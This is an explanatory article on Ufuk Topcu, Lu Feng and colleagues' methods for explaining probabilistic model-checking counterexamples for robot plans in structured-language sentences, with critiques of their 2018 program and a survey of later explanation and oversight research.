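# Ufuk Topcu and colleagues on explaining counterexamples and planning failures in structured language

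## Checking robot missions and reading the failures, up to 2016

Model checking automatically and exhaustively tests a mathematical model of a system against a precisely stated requirement. Engineers developed it to find design errors in hardware and software, and by the early 2010s researchers were also applying it to mission plans for robots and drones. When a model violates its requirement, the software returns a counterexample as evidence. For a conventional program, one sequence of steps that ends in the error is often enough. But for a robot whose movements depend partly on chance, the counterexample tends to be a long list of such sequences or a piece of a large graph, which the operator (the person who supervises, directs or approves what the robot does) may not be able to understand.

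Ufuk Topcu, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, works on automatically building controllers with mathematical guarantees, and took up this problem with several colleagues in the 2010s. Topcu's 2016 project for NASA, *Explainable and Scalable Planning with Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications*, dealt with human spaceflight, where planners must cope with faulty equipment, changing requirements and the limits of the crew. Laura Humphrey, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, studies how model checking can help people who plan drone missions. Lu Feng, a computer scientist first at the University of Pennsylvania and then at the University of Virginia, led the group's papers on drone operators and, in 2018, its method for describing a violation in as few template sentences as possible. Mahsa Ghasemi also worked on that method. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn,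 Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) surveys the wider field.

### A robot in a warehouse

*Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small warehouse floor with nine cells in three rows of three. The charging station is in the top left corner and the delivery area is in the top right. The pick-up area is in the middle of the bottom row, and the corner cell beside it is a zone for human workers. The robot has to take parts from the pick-up area to the delivery area, and it stops if it enters the human zone. Its movements are unreliable. If it tries to go east from the charging station, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends up one cell to the south with probability 0.1.

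A model like this is a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state the robot chooses an action, and the next state is then random. A strategy is a rule that fixes which action the robot takes in each state. States also have propositions, which are labels such as "in charging station" that are true or false there. The example requires that the robot enter the human zone with probability at most 0.3. This is a reachability requirement, which limits the probability of ever reaching certain states.

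To test this, a model checker works out p(s), the highest probability of reaching the human zone from state s under any strategy. In the human zone itself p is 1, and in states from which the robot can never get there it is 0. For every other state,

p(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′)

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the robot from s to s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states. Number the cells from 1 at the charging station, row by row. From cell 1 the robot can try to go east to cell 2 or south to cell 4, so p(1) is the larger of 0.9·p(2) + 0.1·p(4) and 0.1·p(2) + 0.9·p(4). The plan fails if p(1) comes out above 0.3.

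Taking the maximum makes this a demanding test, since the limit has to hold for every choice the model leaves open. In their survey *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues explain that it is enough to check the worst strategy, and that there is always a worst strategy that assigns one fixed action to each state.

### Why one bad path is not enough

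If a requirement forbids a state outright, a single path to that state refutes it. A requirement that limits the probability of reaching the state to 0.1 allows some bad paths, so refuting it can take several. Suppose a robot passes the edge of a human zone three times on its round, with a 0.04 chance of entering each time. The path on which it enters at the first pass has probability 0.04. The path on which it first enters at the second pass has probability 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384, and for the third pass the probability is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.0369. The two most likely paths add up to only 0.0784, which is below the limit. All three add up to about 0.115, so the counterexample has to include all three.

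In 2009, *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Han, Katoen and Damman, turned the search for such sets into a route-finding problem. A path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities. Giving each step the weight −log P, where P is the step's probability, turns that product into a sum and makes the most probable path the shortest route through a graph. Existing algorithms can then list the routes from shortest to longest, and the search stops as soon as their total probability exceeds the limit. The resulting set contains as few paths as possible and has the highest total probability of any set that size.

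A set of paths like this can prove that a model breaks its limit while giving almost no idea of how badly. In a worked example from Ábrahám and colleagues, the limit is 0.4 and the most probable bad paths have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The search stops after three paths, whose probabilities add up to 0.4375, but the true probability of reaching the forbidden state is 11/12. The third path could have been either of the two with probability 1/16, so whether a given path appears in the evidence can be a matter of chance.

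For an MDP, the list of paths must also include a strategy, because the paths' probabilities can be added together only if the robot makes consistent choices along all of them.

A reader can follow a single path knowing only what the states and actions mean, but a counterexample can contain a great many paths. Han and colleagues tested their method on a protocol that computers in a ring use to elect a leader, and found that the number of paths in a counterexample can grow doubly exponentially with the protocol's parameters, such as the number of computers. Loops add even more, because a robot that can shuttle between two cells before it slips produces a new path for every number of rounds. Han and colleagues therefore proposed regular expressions, which use one symbol for "repeat this any number of times". This shortens the list considerably, but few drone operators will have learned the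 notation.

### Subsystems and commands

A counterexample can also be given as the part of the model that the paths run through, instead of as a list of paths. A critical subsystem is a part of an MDP within which the probability of reaching the forbidden states already exceeds the limit. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2014), in *Minimal Counterexamples for Linear-Time Probabilistic Verification*, looked for the critical subsystem with the fewest states. One of their methods uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A subsystem includes every path that stays inside it, even if the path repeats a loop many times.

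In the warehouse, the smallest critical subsystem has six of the nine cells: all but the delivery area, the cell to its left and the cell below it. To use it, a reader must be able to follow a graph of states and transitions, know which action the strategy picks in each state, and see how the probabilities along the arrows combine. Feng and colleagues consider even this six-state graph hard to interpret. I would be surprised if</br>

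## The 2018 method for describing a violation in the fewest sentences

Feng and colleagues presented their method in 2018 at ICRA, a robotics conference. A user supplies the MDP of the mission plan, the reachability requirement that the plan breaks, and a sentence template. The software returns a critical subsystem and a few English sentences about what the robot does in it. Feng and colleagues call this combination an explainable counterexample.

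Most earlier research on language and robots worked in the other direction, translating people's instructions into commands for the machine. Feng and colleagues mention one system, by Lignos and others, that builds a robot's controller from requirements written in English. If no controller can satisfy them all, the system returns a minimal set of the user's own sentences that cannot be met together. The 2018 method has to generate its own sentences because nobody has written any about the states of an MDP.

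### The template

The paper uses a single template, "The robot (action) when (proposition)". The action is one of the robot's five actions, which are moving east, south, west or north, and stopping. The proposition is one or more labels that are true in the state, joined by "and". In cell 6 of the warehouse, for instance, the robot "moves north when south of delivery area and north of human zone".

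Each pairing of an action with a label gives exactly one sentence, so the software can list every possible sentence before it starts. The warehouse example has 12 propositions and allows only one per sentence, so there are 5 × 12 = 60 sentences. Allowing any combination of the 12 would give 5 × 4,095 = 20,475, but many of these could never be true. For example, the robot cannot be in the charging station and the human zone at once.

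The wording can only be as good as the labels. Cell 1 has two relevant labels, "in charging station" and "north of pick-up area". The pick-up area is in the middle column and cell 1 is in the left one, so "north of" must mean anywhere in a higher row, not just directly above. Feng and colleagues treat the template, actions and propositions as specific to each domain, so a drone mission would need its own vocabulary. They expect other templates to work similarly.

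A sentence of this kind may be true in only some of the cells it covers. "The robot moves south when north of pick-up area" may be included because of a single cell in the counterexample, even if the robot does something else in another cell with the same label. The paper therefore calls an explanation an over-approximation of the robot's behavior.

### What counts as a good explanation

Feng and colleagues define three properties that they want an explanation to have.

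An explanation is sound if each of its sentences describes the robot's behavior in at least one state of the counterexample, meaning a state where the sentence's action is available and its propositions are true. The warehouse explanation would be unsound if it included a sentence about what the robot does in the delivery area, because that cell is not in the critical subsystem.

A list of sentences is complete if exactly one sentence describes the robot's behavior in each state of the counterexample. That sentence must name the action the strategy assigns to the state and propositions that are true there. A list that described the robot's path to the pick-up area but not what it did there would be incomplete.

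The task is to find a sound and complete explanation with as few sentences as possible. Minimality depends only on the number of sentences, not on their length or the number of states in the subsystem.

### Searching for the evidence and its description together

Finding the smallest critical subsystem first and describing it afterwards can take more sentences than necessary, because a small subsystem may need a long description. Suppose one critical subsystem has five cells, each of which needs its own sentence. Another has nine cells. In eight of them the robot moves south and the label "north of pick-up area" is true, so one sentence covers all eight, and in the ninth the robot stops. A search for the fewest states would return the first subsystem, which takes five sentences to describe. The second takes only two and is equally good evidence that the plan breaks its limit.

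The central idea of Feng and colleagues' paper is to include the sentences in the search itself. A single MILP produces the counterexample and explains it at the same time, although Moreira and Campos (2024), in *A Language for Explaining Counterexamples*, describe these as two successive steps.

The program has three kinds of variables:

- p(s) is a number between 0 and 1 for each state s. It tracks the probability of reaching a forbidden state from s inside the subsystem.
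- θ(s, a) is 1 if the strategy picks action a in state s, and 0 otherwise.
- μ(a, i) is 1 if the explanation includes the sentence made from action a and proposition i, and 0 otherwise. If the template allows combined propositions, i can also stand for a combination.

For the warehouse, this means 9 probabilities, 11 action variables and 60 sentence variables. Cell 1 has two of the action variables because the robot can go east or south from there. If every cell has at least one action, the robot can have a choice in only one other cell.

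In the table below, λ is the limit and P(s, a, s′) is the transition probability, as before. The line numbers are the paper's.

| Line | Formula | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| (1a) | minimize Σ μ(a, i) | sum over all possible sentences |
| (1b) | p(s) > λ | the initial state |
| (1c) | p(s) = 1 | every forbidden state |
| (1d) | p(s) ≤ (1 − θ(s, a)) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′) | every other state s and each action a available there; sum over next states s′ |
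| (1e) | p(s) ≤ Σ θ(s, a) | every state that is not forbidden; sum over its actions |
| (1f) | θ(s, a) ≤ Σ μ(a, i) | every state that is not forbidden and each of its actions; sum over propositions i true in s |

### The constraints for the first cell

The objective (1a) is the number of sentences. Constraint (1b) ensures that any solution is a counterexample. In the warehouse, it becomes p(1) > 0.3, and constraint (1c) becomes p(9) = 1.

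Constraint (1d) carries the probabilities from cell to cell. With the same 0.9 and 0.1 as before, the two actions available in cell 1 give two inequalities:

p(1) ≤ (1 − θ(1, east)) + 0.9·p(2) + 0.1·p(4)

p(1) ≤ (1 − θ(1, south)) + 0.1·p(2) + 0.9·p(4)

Suppose the strategy picks south. Then θ(1, south) is 1, the bracket disappears, and p(1) can be at most the average of p(2) and p(4), weighted by the chances of ending up in each. Because θ(1, east) is 0, the right-hand side of the inequality for east is at least 1. Since p(1) can never be more than 1, that inequality has no effect. Wimmer and colleagues used the same device, which keeps the program linear, in their 2014 search for the smallest critical subsystem. Multiplying each action variable by the probabilities that follow from it would state the condition more directly, but the program would then contain products of unknowns.

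Constraint (1d) uses "at most" so that the solver can set p(1) below the true probability but not above it. If p(1) can exceed 0.3, the true probability must therefore exceed 0.3 too. This reasoning assumes that the strategy never traps the robot in a loop. Wimmer and colleagues add constraints to exclude that case, but the 2018 program does not.

For cell 1, constraint (1e) reads

p(1) ≤ θ(1, east) + θ(1, south)

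If the strategy picks neither action, p(1) has to be 0. The same constraint lets the solver drop a cell from the subsystem by picking no action there. Feng and colleagues say (1e) ensures that the strategy chooses one action in each state. The formula also allows two, but a second action has no benefit, because it would add another upper limit on the probability and might require another sentence.

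In the solution, cell 2 is outside the subsystem, so p(2) is 0. With south as the action in cell 1, p(1) can be at most 0.9·p(4), so p(4) must be above one third to show the violation. Going east would not work without cell 2, because p(1) could then be at most 0.1·p(4), which is no more than 0.1 and well under the limit.

Constraint (1f) brings in the sentences. With the two labels of cell 1, it becomes

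θ(1, east) ≤ μ(east, in charging station) + μ(east, north of pick-up area)

θ(1, south) ≤ μ(south, in charging station) + μ(south, north of pick-up area)

If the strategy picks south, the left-hand side of the inequality for south is 1, so at least one variable on the right must be 1 too. This means the explanation must include "moves south when in charging station" or "moves south when north of pick-up area". The solver can choose either. The variable μ(south, north of pick-up area) also appears on the right-hand side for cells 4 and 5, because they have the same label. Once the solver has set it to 1 for one of these cells, it can use the same sentence for the other two without adding another to the explanation.

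The action variables link the two halves of the program. With (1f) and the objective, each action the solver uses to build up the probability also needs a sentence, so the number of sentences affects which cells and actions end up in the counterexample. The remaining constraints alone describe a search for any critical subsystem.

### From commands to sentences

Earlier work had also minimized something a person can read. In *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2013) looked for the fewest commands, or lines of a model's source code, that are enough to violate the requirement.

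The 2013 MILP has a yes-or-no variable for each command, much as the 2018 program has one for each sentence, and several other constraints are nearly the same. An important difference is how these variables connect to the model. In the 2013 program, a transition can contribute to the violation only if the solver has selected every command that produces it, whereas in the 2018 program an action needs just one of the sentences that could describe it. The 2018 solver therefore chooses the wording as well as the behavior, and can look for wording that fits many states.

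Wimmer and colleagues also include a small tie-breaking term in their objective. It favors the set of commands with the highest probability of reaching the forbidden states when several sets are equally small. The 2018 objective counts only sentences, so the solver may return any of the shortest explanations.

Wimmer and colleagues proved that a similar problem, deciding whether a sufficiently small set of commands exists, is NP-complete, so researchers do not expect any algorithm to be fast on every model. MILP solvers usually begin with an easier version of the problem that lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. They then split the problem into cases, such as "this sentence is in" and "this sentence is out", and discard any case that cannot beat the best solution found so far.

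### Six sentences and four

The critical subsystem in the warehouse contains cells 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Feng and colleagues first give an explanation with a separate sentence for each cell, which they consider sound and complete but not minimal. Their MILP solution covers the same six cells in four sentences.

| Cell | One sentence per cell | Reported MILP solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot moves south when in charging station | The robot moves south when north of pick-up area |
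| 4 | The robot moves south when south of charging station | Same sentence as for cell 1 |
| 5 | The robot moves south when north of pick-up area | Same sentence as for cell 1 |
| 7 | The robot moves east when west of pick-up area | Unchanged |
| 8 | The robot moves north when in pick-up area | Unchanged |
| 9 | The robot stops when in human zone | Unchanged |

The reduction in sentences comes entirely from the top three rows. The longer list already used the sentence about moving south when north of the pick-up area to describe cell 5. That sentence is also true of cells 1 and 4, so the sentences that mention the charging station are unnecessary.

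Describing these six cells takes at least four sentences, because each sentence names one action and the robot uses four different ones: it moves south, east and north, and it stops. Strictly, the program does not require the sentence about stopping in cell 9, because constraint (1f) does not apply to forbidden states, but the reported solution includes it. This subsystem is also the one with the fewest states, so in this small example the joint search changes only the wording.

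On the map, the human zone borders only cells 6 and 8. Cell 6 is outside the subsystem, so the robot must enter the zone from the pick-up area in cell 8. The strategy there is to move north, and the robot enters the human zone when that move goes wrong. If the move succeeds, the robot reaches cell 5, where the strategy is to move south, back towards the pick-up area and the same risk. This is not a sensible way to plan a delivery, but it counts as a counterexample because the model allows it.

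### Putting the sentences in order

The solver returns the four sentences as an unordered set. A reader who saw "The robot stops when in human zone" first would find the rest harder to follow, so Feng and colleagues add a short procedure, Algorithm 1, that puts the sentences in roughly the order the robot would carry them out.

The procedure keeps a queue of cells to visit and an initially empty list of sentences. It takes the first cell in the queue, looks up the action that the strategy assigns to it, and finds a selected sentence that has this action and a proposition true in the cell. If the sentence is not yet in the list, the procedure adds it at the end. It then adds the cells that the robot could reach next to the back of the queue, leaving out any whose probability p is 0, and repeats these steps until the queue is empty. The published steps omit a check that a working version needs,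 which is to skip cells already handled. Without it, the procedure would keep adding cells 5 and 8 to the queue, because each can be reached from the other.

In the warehouse, the queue starts with cell 1. The action there is south, so "The robot moves south when north of pick-up area" becomes the first sentence in the list. From cell 1 the robot could end up in cell 4 or cell 2, but p(2) is 0, so the method adds only cell 4 to the queue.

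Cell 4 has the same sentence, which is already in the list, so the procedure adds nothing to the list and puts cells 5 and 7 in the queue. Cell 5 has that sentence too, so the procedure only puts cell 8 in the queue. At cell 7, it adds the sentence about moving east when west of the pick-up area. At cell 8, it adds the sentence about moving north when in the pick-up area and puts cell 9 in the queue. At cell 9, it adds the sentence about stopping in the human zone.

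Feng and colleagues describe this ordering as based on topological sorting, which arranges the points of a graph so that each comes before the points it leads to. Because new cells go to the back of the queue, the procedure in effect visits cells in order of how few moves they are from the start. The finished list may not match any single journey. For instance, a robot that slips east from cell 4 into cell 5 can reach the pick-up area without passing through cell 7, so the sentence about moving east would not apply to its journey.

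## What the 2018 results show and where the method falls short

### Five larger warehouses

Feng and colleagues tested their method on five square grids with 10 to 50 cells on a side. The maps have the same four locations as the small warehouse, plus a magnetic field that makes the robot's sensors less accurate. A robot that tries to go south inside the field might, for example, end up one cell to the east with probability 0.1. The robot's probability of entering the human zone must be at most 0.1.

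For comparison, Topcu and colleagues implemented the 2014 method of Wimmer and colleagues, which searches for the critical subsystem with the fewest states and produces no sentences. They ran both methods on a laptop and allowed up to an hour for each run.

| Grid | States in the model | Transitions | Fewest states: subsystem | Fewest states: time | Fewest sentences: subsystem | Fewest sentences: time |
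|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 208 | 9 states | 0.11 s | 9 states | 1.39 s |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 788 | 19 states | 24.86 s | 39 states | 4.43 s |
| 30 × 30 | 900 | 1,768 | none found | over 1 hour | 29 states | 1.54 s |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 3,148 | none found | over 1 hour | 79 states | 17.45 s |
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 4,928 | none found | over 1 hour | 99 states | 32.33 s |

The new method found a three-sentence explanation for every grid. The older method was about 12 times faster on the smallest grid, but slower on the next one, and it ran out of time on the other three.

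Feng and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to their program having fewer variables. This can't be the whole reason, because on the smallest grid the new program had fewer yes-or-no variables (242 against 309) and the same number of real-valued ones, yet took longer. On the two smallest grids, both programs had far fewer real-valued variables than the model had states, presumably because the software had removed cells that could not matter. On the three largest, the new program still had fewer real-valued variables than states, but the older one had one for every state. The paper does not explain why. If the software simplified only the new program on these grids, the time-outs exaggerate the new method's advantage.

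The fact that three sentences were always enough is also less impressive than it looks, because the layout of the map stays the same as the grid grows, and a label such as "north of pick-up area" covers a whole region however many cells are in it. The larger grids also don't seem to have added much uncertainty. In all five grids, the number of transitions equals the number of pairs of neighboring cells plus 28 (180 + 28 for the smallest). The 28 should have grown if the part of the map where the robot can slip had grown with the grid. The experiment therefore shows that the program can handle a few thousand states, but not that it can describe a complicated violation briefly. The paper includes none of the sentences from these grids.

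On the 400-state grid, the new method returned a subsystem of 39 states, although 19 would have been enough to prove the violation. The smaller subsystem could probably have been described in three sentences too. On the 10 × 10 and 30 × 30 grids, three sentences covered subsystems of 9 and 29 states, one fewer than the number of cells on a side, and a 19-state subsystem would fit this pattern. The objective did not favor smaller subsystems, but adding a very small penalty for each chosen action would make it do so when two explanations have the same number of sentences.

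### A loop that passes for a violation

Feng and colleagues state as a theorem that solving their program gives a minimal, sound and complete explanation of a violation, and they sketch a proof. Checking the printed formulas by hand reveals several problems. The most serious is that the formulas do not require the chosen actions to lead to a forbidden state.

Suppose a robot starts in cell A, where it can either wait or go east to cell B. From B it can go south into a forbidden cell, and all of its moves are reliable. The real violation consists of going east and then south, which takes two sentences to describe. But the solver can also pick "wait" in A. Because waiting leads back to A, constraint (1d) for that action becomes

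p(A) ≤ (1 − 1) + p(A)

This is true for any value of p(A), so the solver can set it to 1. Constraint (1e) allows this because the strategy has an action in A. B needs no action, so the explanation is a single sentence, "The robot waits when in A". A robot that follows this strategy never enters the forbidden cell, yet the program treats it as certain to do so. The correct explanation needs two sentences, so the solver will choose this shorter one. The model checker's result that the plan breaks its limit is still right, but the explanation is wrong.

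Researchers already knew about this problem. A survey by Ábrahám and colleagues gives an example with a single looping state. In *Counterexamples in Probabilistic Verification* (2015), Jansen gives another in which two states lead only to each other, and both can have probability 1 even though neither can reach the target. Jansen describes the constraints that exclude such cases as "not optional".

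Those constraints, which Wimmer and colleagues also use, give a number r(s) between 0 and 1 to each state from which some strategy could avoid the forbidden states forever. If a chosen action leads only to states of this kind, the solver must mark at least one of its transitions by setting a yes-or-no variable t(s, s′) to 1. Every such transition must satisfy

r(s) < r(s′) + (1 − t(s, s′))

When t(s, s′) is 1, r must be higher in the next state than in the current one. Waiting in A would require r(A) < r(A), which is impossible, so the solver can no longer choose it. Longer loops are also impossible, because r would have to keep rising and still return to its starting value.

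This could be added to the 2018 program without much redesign. The program for finding the fewest commands, which Ábrahám and colleagues reproduce, has much the same structure and already includes constraints of this kind. But the extra variables would probably slow the 2018 program, so the times in the table may not apply to a corrected version.

The paper doesn't say whether the code behind the experiment had this protection. On the three largest grids, the older program had exactly one real-valued variable per state, so none were left for the numbers r(s). Either the r(s) were unnecessary for these models or they were omitted from the comparison. The fault may not have affected the results. The transition counts suggest that the robot could cross most cell boundaries in only one direction, and such a grid may have few loops.

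### Smaller gaps in the definitions

The other faults are easier to repair. Because constraint (1f) skips forbidden states, the printed program needs at most three sentences for the nine-cell warehouse, but the paper reports four. Without the sentence about stopping in the human zone, the explanation would be incomplete by the paper's definition, so the code presumably differs from the printed program.

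One solution is to add the missing sentence after the solver finishes. Extending constraints (1e) and (1f) to forbidden states would also work in this example. But in a model with several forbidden states, the explanation would have to cover all of them, even those the robot never reaches, because (1c) gives each one probability 1.

The definition of soundness is too weak because a sentence's action only has to be available in some state of the counterexample, even if the strategy doesn't choose it. "The robot moves east when in charging station" would therefore count as sound in the warehouse, although the strategy sends the robot south from there. The program would not return this sentence, since dropping it makes the explanation shorter. Making the definition refer to the chosen action instead of an available one would be enough to fix it.

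Completeness, by contrast, is too strict, because it requires exactly one sentence per state. Suppose a robot moves south in three cells, one labeled only X, one labeled only Y, and one labeled both. The first two cells need a sentence each, but both sentences also describe the third cell, so no explanation of this subsystem can satisfy the definition. Requiring at least one sentence per state would solve this without harm to the reader.

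The ordering procedure, Algorithm 1, would never stop on the paper's own example because it keeps no record of the cells it has already handled. Adding this record is a routine change.

### What the sentences leave out

Even with these repairs, the sentences would omit much of what an operator needs to know. In the warehouse example, a reader learns that the robot moves north from the pick-up area and then that it stops in the human zone, which is to the east. The reader can't tell how the robot got there, because the template has no slot for what happens after an action or how likely that is.

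The explanation also omits the limit and the probability of breaking it. The solver's value for p(1) isn't a reliable substitute for that probability, because the constraints allow it to be lower than the true value. A separate calculation on the finished subsystem would give the correct figure.

In the larger grids, the robot slips because of the magnetic field. A sentence could mention the field if the model had a label for it, but the objective does not favor that label over any other. The sentences also don't suggest a remedy, such as which action to forbid or which route to change. Ábrahám and colleagues mention methods for finding the most responsible causes within a counterexample, and one that turns counterexamples into fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine. The 2018 method does not use any of these.

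An over-approximation can also mislead its reader. "The robot moves south when north of pick-up area" seems to cover cell 6, which is in a higher row than the pick-up area, but in one of the paper's sample sentences, the robot moves north there. An operator who has only the list can't tell where the exceptions are.

The program could rule out such exceptions inside the counterexample with one more kind of constraint:

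μ(a, i) + θ(s, b) ≤ 1

for every state s where proposition i is true and every action b other than a. The explanation could then include "moves south when north of pick-up area" only if the strategy never chose a different action in a state with that label. This would often take more sentences. If two states had the same labels but needed different actions, no explanation would be possible until someone added a label to tell them apart. States outside the counterexample, such as cell 6, could still be exceptions.

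Feng and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the explanations, so their evidence that the explanations are easier to understand is that they contain few sentences.

### Later ways of putting counterexamples into words

Feng and colleagues planned to extend the method to more expressive requirements and to more flexible templates, closer to natural language. Other researchers later made progress on both, mostly for models without probabilities.

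Moreira and Campos's 2024 language is used to explain counterexamples from NuSMV, a model checker that returns a single path when a requirement fails. It covers requirements in computation tree logic, which can express conditions such as "in every state of every possible future, either the error code is 0 or the machine is in its error state". Someone first writes text templates for different forms of requirement and plain-English phrases for the system's variables. The software then picks a template that fits the requirement and fills it in with these phrases and with values from the path.

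In Moreira and Campos's example, a washing machine detects too much laundry, sets its error code to 4 and enters its error state. After someone removes some of the laundry, the machine moves on to checking the door, but the error code is still 4. The generated text gives the requirement, which the 2018 sentences never mention, along with the state where it fails and the values of both variables there. It leaves out the overloading and the fact that the machine left its error state without clearing the code, so an engineer still has to find the cause in the path. The software doesn't look for the shortest explanation, and if no template fits, it produces no explanation. Moreira and Campos left user studies and the use of generative AI for future work.

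By 2026, other researchers were using language models to explain counterexamples. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system for checking hardware designs. When a check fails, the system gives a language model the failed property, a short part of the counterexample and the most relevant signal changes, and prompts it for a concise explanation. The explanation is meant to identify the right moment, signals and mechanism without adding claims that the counterexample does not support.

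Such additions are a real risk when a language model writes the explanation, because it can invent details such as a location. The 2018 software cannot, because its template builds every sentence from an action and a label in the formal model. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) measured how often explanations contain errors of this kind. They used 420 pieces of evidence from checks of financial compliance processes, including counterexamples and proofs that a requirement holds. One model put the evidence into words, a second tried to reconstruct it from the words alone, and a conventional program compared the result with the original. An explanation passed if the reconstruction contained no incorrect facts, even if it omitted some of the original ones.

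The best of 16 pairings of general-purpose language models passed in 76.1% of cases. Their typical mistakes were misspelling state names, leaving states out of long lists and assigning states to the wrong part of the evidence. A small network that Rodriguez and colleagues trained for the task, which copies names directly from the evidence, passed in 90.0%.

That comparison favors the small network. For some kinds of evidence, it produced 37 versions and kept the one whose reconstruction recovered the most facts, while each pair of language models had one attempt. With a single fixed setting, the network scored only 61.7%. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that 37 attempts per explanation would be too slow and expensive with large language models, but this argument concerns speed and expense, not accuracy. They also report that the people responsible for the processes found the explanations understandable,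 though they did not formally study this.

For MDPs, the closest recent work tests whether language models get right the facts that a good explanation would need. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, asked three models about seven MDPs, including a slippery grid and a delivery task. The questions included which action is best in a state, which of two states is safer, and how likely the agent is to reach its goal. A probabilistic model checker supplied the correct answers. On questions chosen to be difficult, the strongest model scored 85%, a mid-sized one 70% and a very small one 43%, compared with 51% for random answers.

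These scores should be read with caution. Gross and Spieker write that a stated probability counts as correct only if it equals the model checker's result, but random answers scored between 45% and 75% on those questions, so the actual scoring was probably more lenient. The test also covers individual facts, not whole explanations, and an explanation could be misleading even if every fact in it were right. The question of which action in a state does the most damage was among the hardest, with an average score of 60%, and an operator reading a counterexample would want to know much the same thing.

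## Explanations and human oversight of planners, 2018 to 2026

In their 2018 paper, Feng and colleagues claim only that their sentences have the "potential advantage of providing diagnostic feedback to humans". They are writing for someone who reviews a mission plan before the robot carries it out. The reviewer can spend an hour comparing the sentences with the map, change the plan and run the model checker again. A misleading explanation wastes the reviewer's time but is unlikely to put a bad plan into operation, because the model checker will also reject the new plan if it still breaks the limit.

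### Reviewing a plan and supervising a robot

An operator supervising a running robot has less time and often no second check. *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) considers an operator who is "on the loop", meaning that the system makes its own decisions and the operator steps in when one looks questionable. An explanation can help this operator understand a decision and know how much to trust it, but it also delays action, and the operator may still make a bad judgment. The paper describes an explanation by its content, effect and cost, and uses probabilistic reasoning to determine when giving one improves the overall result.

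Suppose an explanation raises the chance that the operator decides correctly from 70% to 90%, and a wrong decision causes a loss of 100 units. The explanation then reduces the average loss by 20 units. It is worth giving if the delay causes a loss of 10 units, but not if the robot is so close to a person that the delay causes a loss of 30. Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022) later evaluated the framework on a realistic industrial control system in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems*.

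Topcu chaired a series of workshops in 2019 and 2020 that covered oversight among many other subjects. They led to *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a collective report by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, so it is not a direct guide to Topcu's own views. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues write that users need a mental model of why a system makes its decisions "so that they can judge when to override the system's actions". They want designers and regulators to be able to interpret verification results, which would include counterexamples. They also warn that people may mistrust or over-trust a system that is unreliable, opaque or surprising, and that coordination between a system and its operator can itself cause failures. They list the lack of continuous human oversight among the things that make autonomous systems hard to certify.

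Topcu and colleagues also argue that checking a design once is probably not enough for systems that learn, because the facts assumed in the check can change while the system runs. They propose verifying such systems provisionally and then continually re-checking the assumptions. With this approach, people would sometimes have to read counterexamples during a mission.

The 2018 sentences would do little to build the mental model that the workshop report calls for. They describe a strategy that breaks the limit, which may not be the strategy the robot would follow, and they give no reasons for any of its actions.

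### Giving reasons for a robot's route

Feng wrote *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) with two colleagues at the University of Virginia, without Topcu. The paper starts from a social science finding that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Its software explains why a robot took one action and not the alternatives. Like the 2018 method, it works on an MDP, but it explains a route the robot has chosen, not a violation.

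Explaining every step of a long route would be tedious, so the software can limit itself to critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference. For each action a in a state s, it calculates

ω(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is the value of the next state, such as the expected distance from there to the destination. A state is critical if the gap between its highest and lowest ω is greater than a threshold that the user sets.

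The paper's example is a map with 25 cells, called grids, on which each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. At grid 10 the robot can go east to grid 11 or south to grid 15. The expected distance to the destination is 6.666 from grid 10, 5.555 from grid 11 and 9.999 from grid 15. This gives

ω(10, east) = 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 5.67

ω(10, south) = 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 9.67

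The gap is 4. With a threshold of 0, grid 10 is therefore a critical state.

An action's responsibility is its ω minus the lowest ω in the same state, so south has a responsibility of 4 and east has 0. Longer distances are worse here, so the action with more responsibility is the one to avoid. The software turns this into "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route," which leaves out how much shorter the route is.

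The software can also give flexibility as a reason. It counts the choices the robot could still face at critical states, of which there are four after going east and two after going south.

Chen and colleagues recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw three maps of 10 × 10 cells, each marked with an optimal route, and seven kinds of explanation for every route. The table shows what these explanations would look like on the 25-cell map.

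| Kind of explanation | Content |
|---|---|
| None | No text |
| One action | "We move east at grid 10." |
| One action, with responsibility | Adds that the move leads to the shortest route |
| One action, with flexibility | Adds that the move leaves the most flexible future route |
| Whole route | All seven moves, without reasons |
| Critical states only | Four moves, and a note that all other decisions give equivalent routes |
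| Critical states, with reasons | The same four moves, with one or both reasons for each |

Participants rated on five-point scales how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. Giving either reason for a single action raised understanding. The shortest-route reason also raised trust, while the flexibility reason hardly affected trust. Participants understood and trusted explanations of only the critical states less than descriptions of the whole route, but spent less time on them. When asked which they preferred, 57.7% chose the whole route and 26.3% the critical states. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer text may have seemed better supported because it appeared to contain more information.

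These ratings measure how well participants felt they understood, and the study did not test whether they did. Every route was optimal, so participants never had to spot a bad one. The statistical tests treat the 2,100 ratings of understanding as if each came from a different person, but every participant gave 21, so the p-values are only a rough guide.

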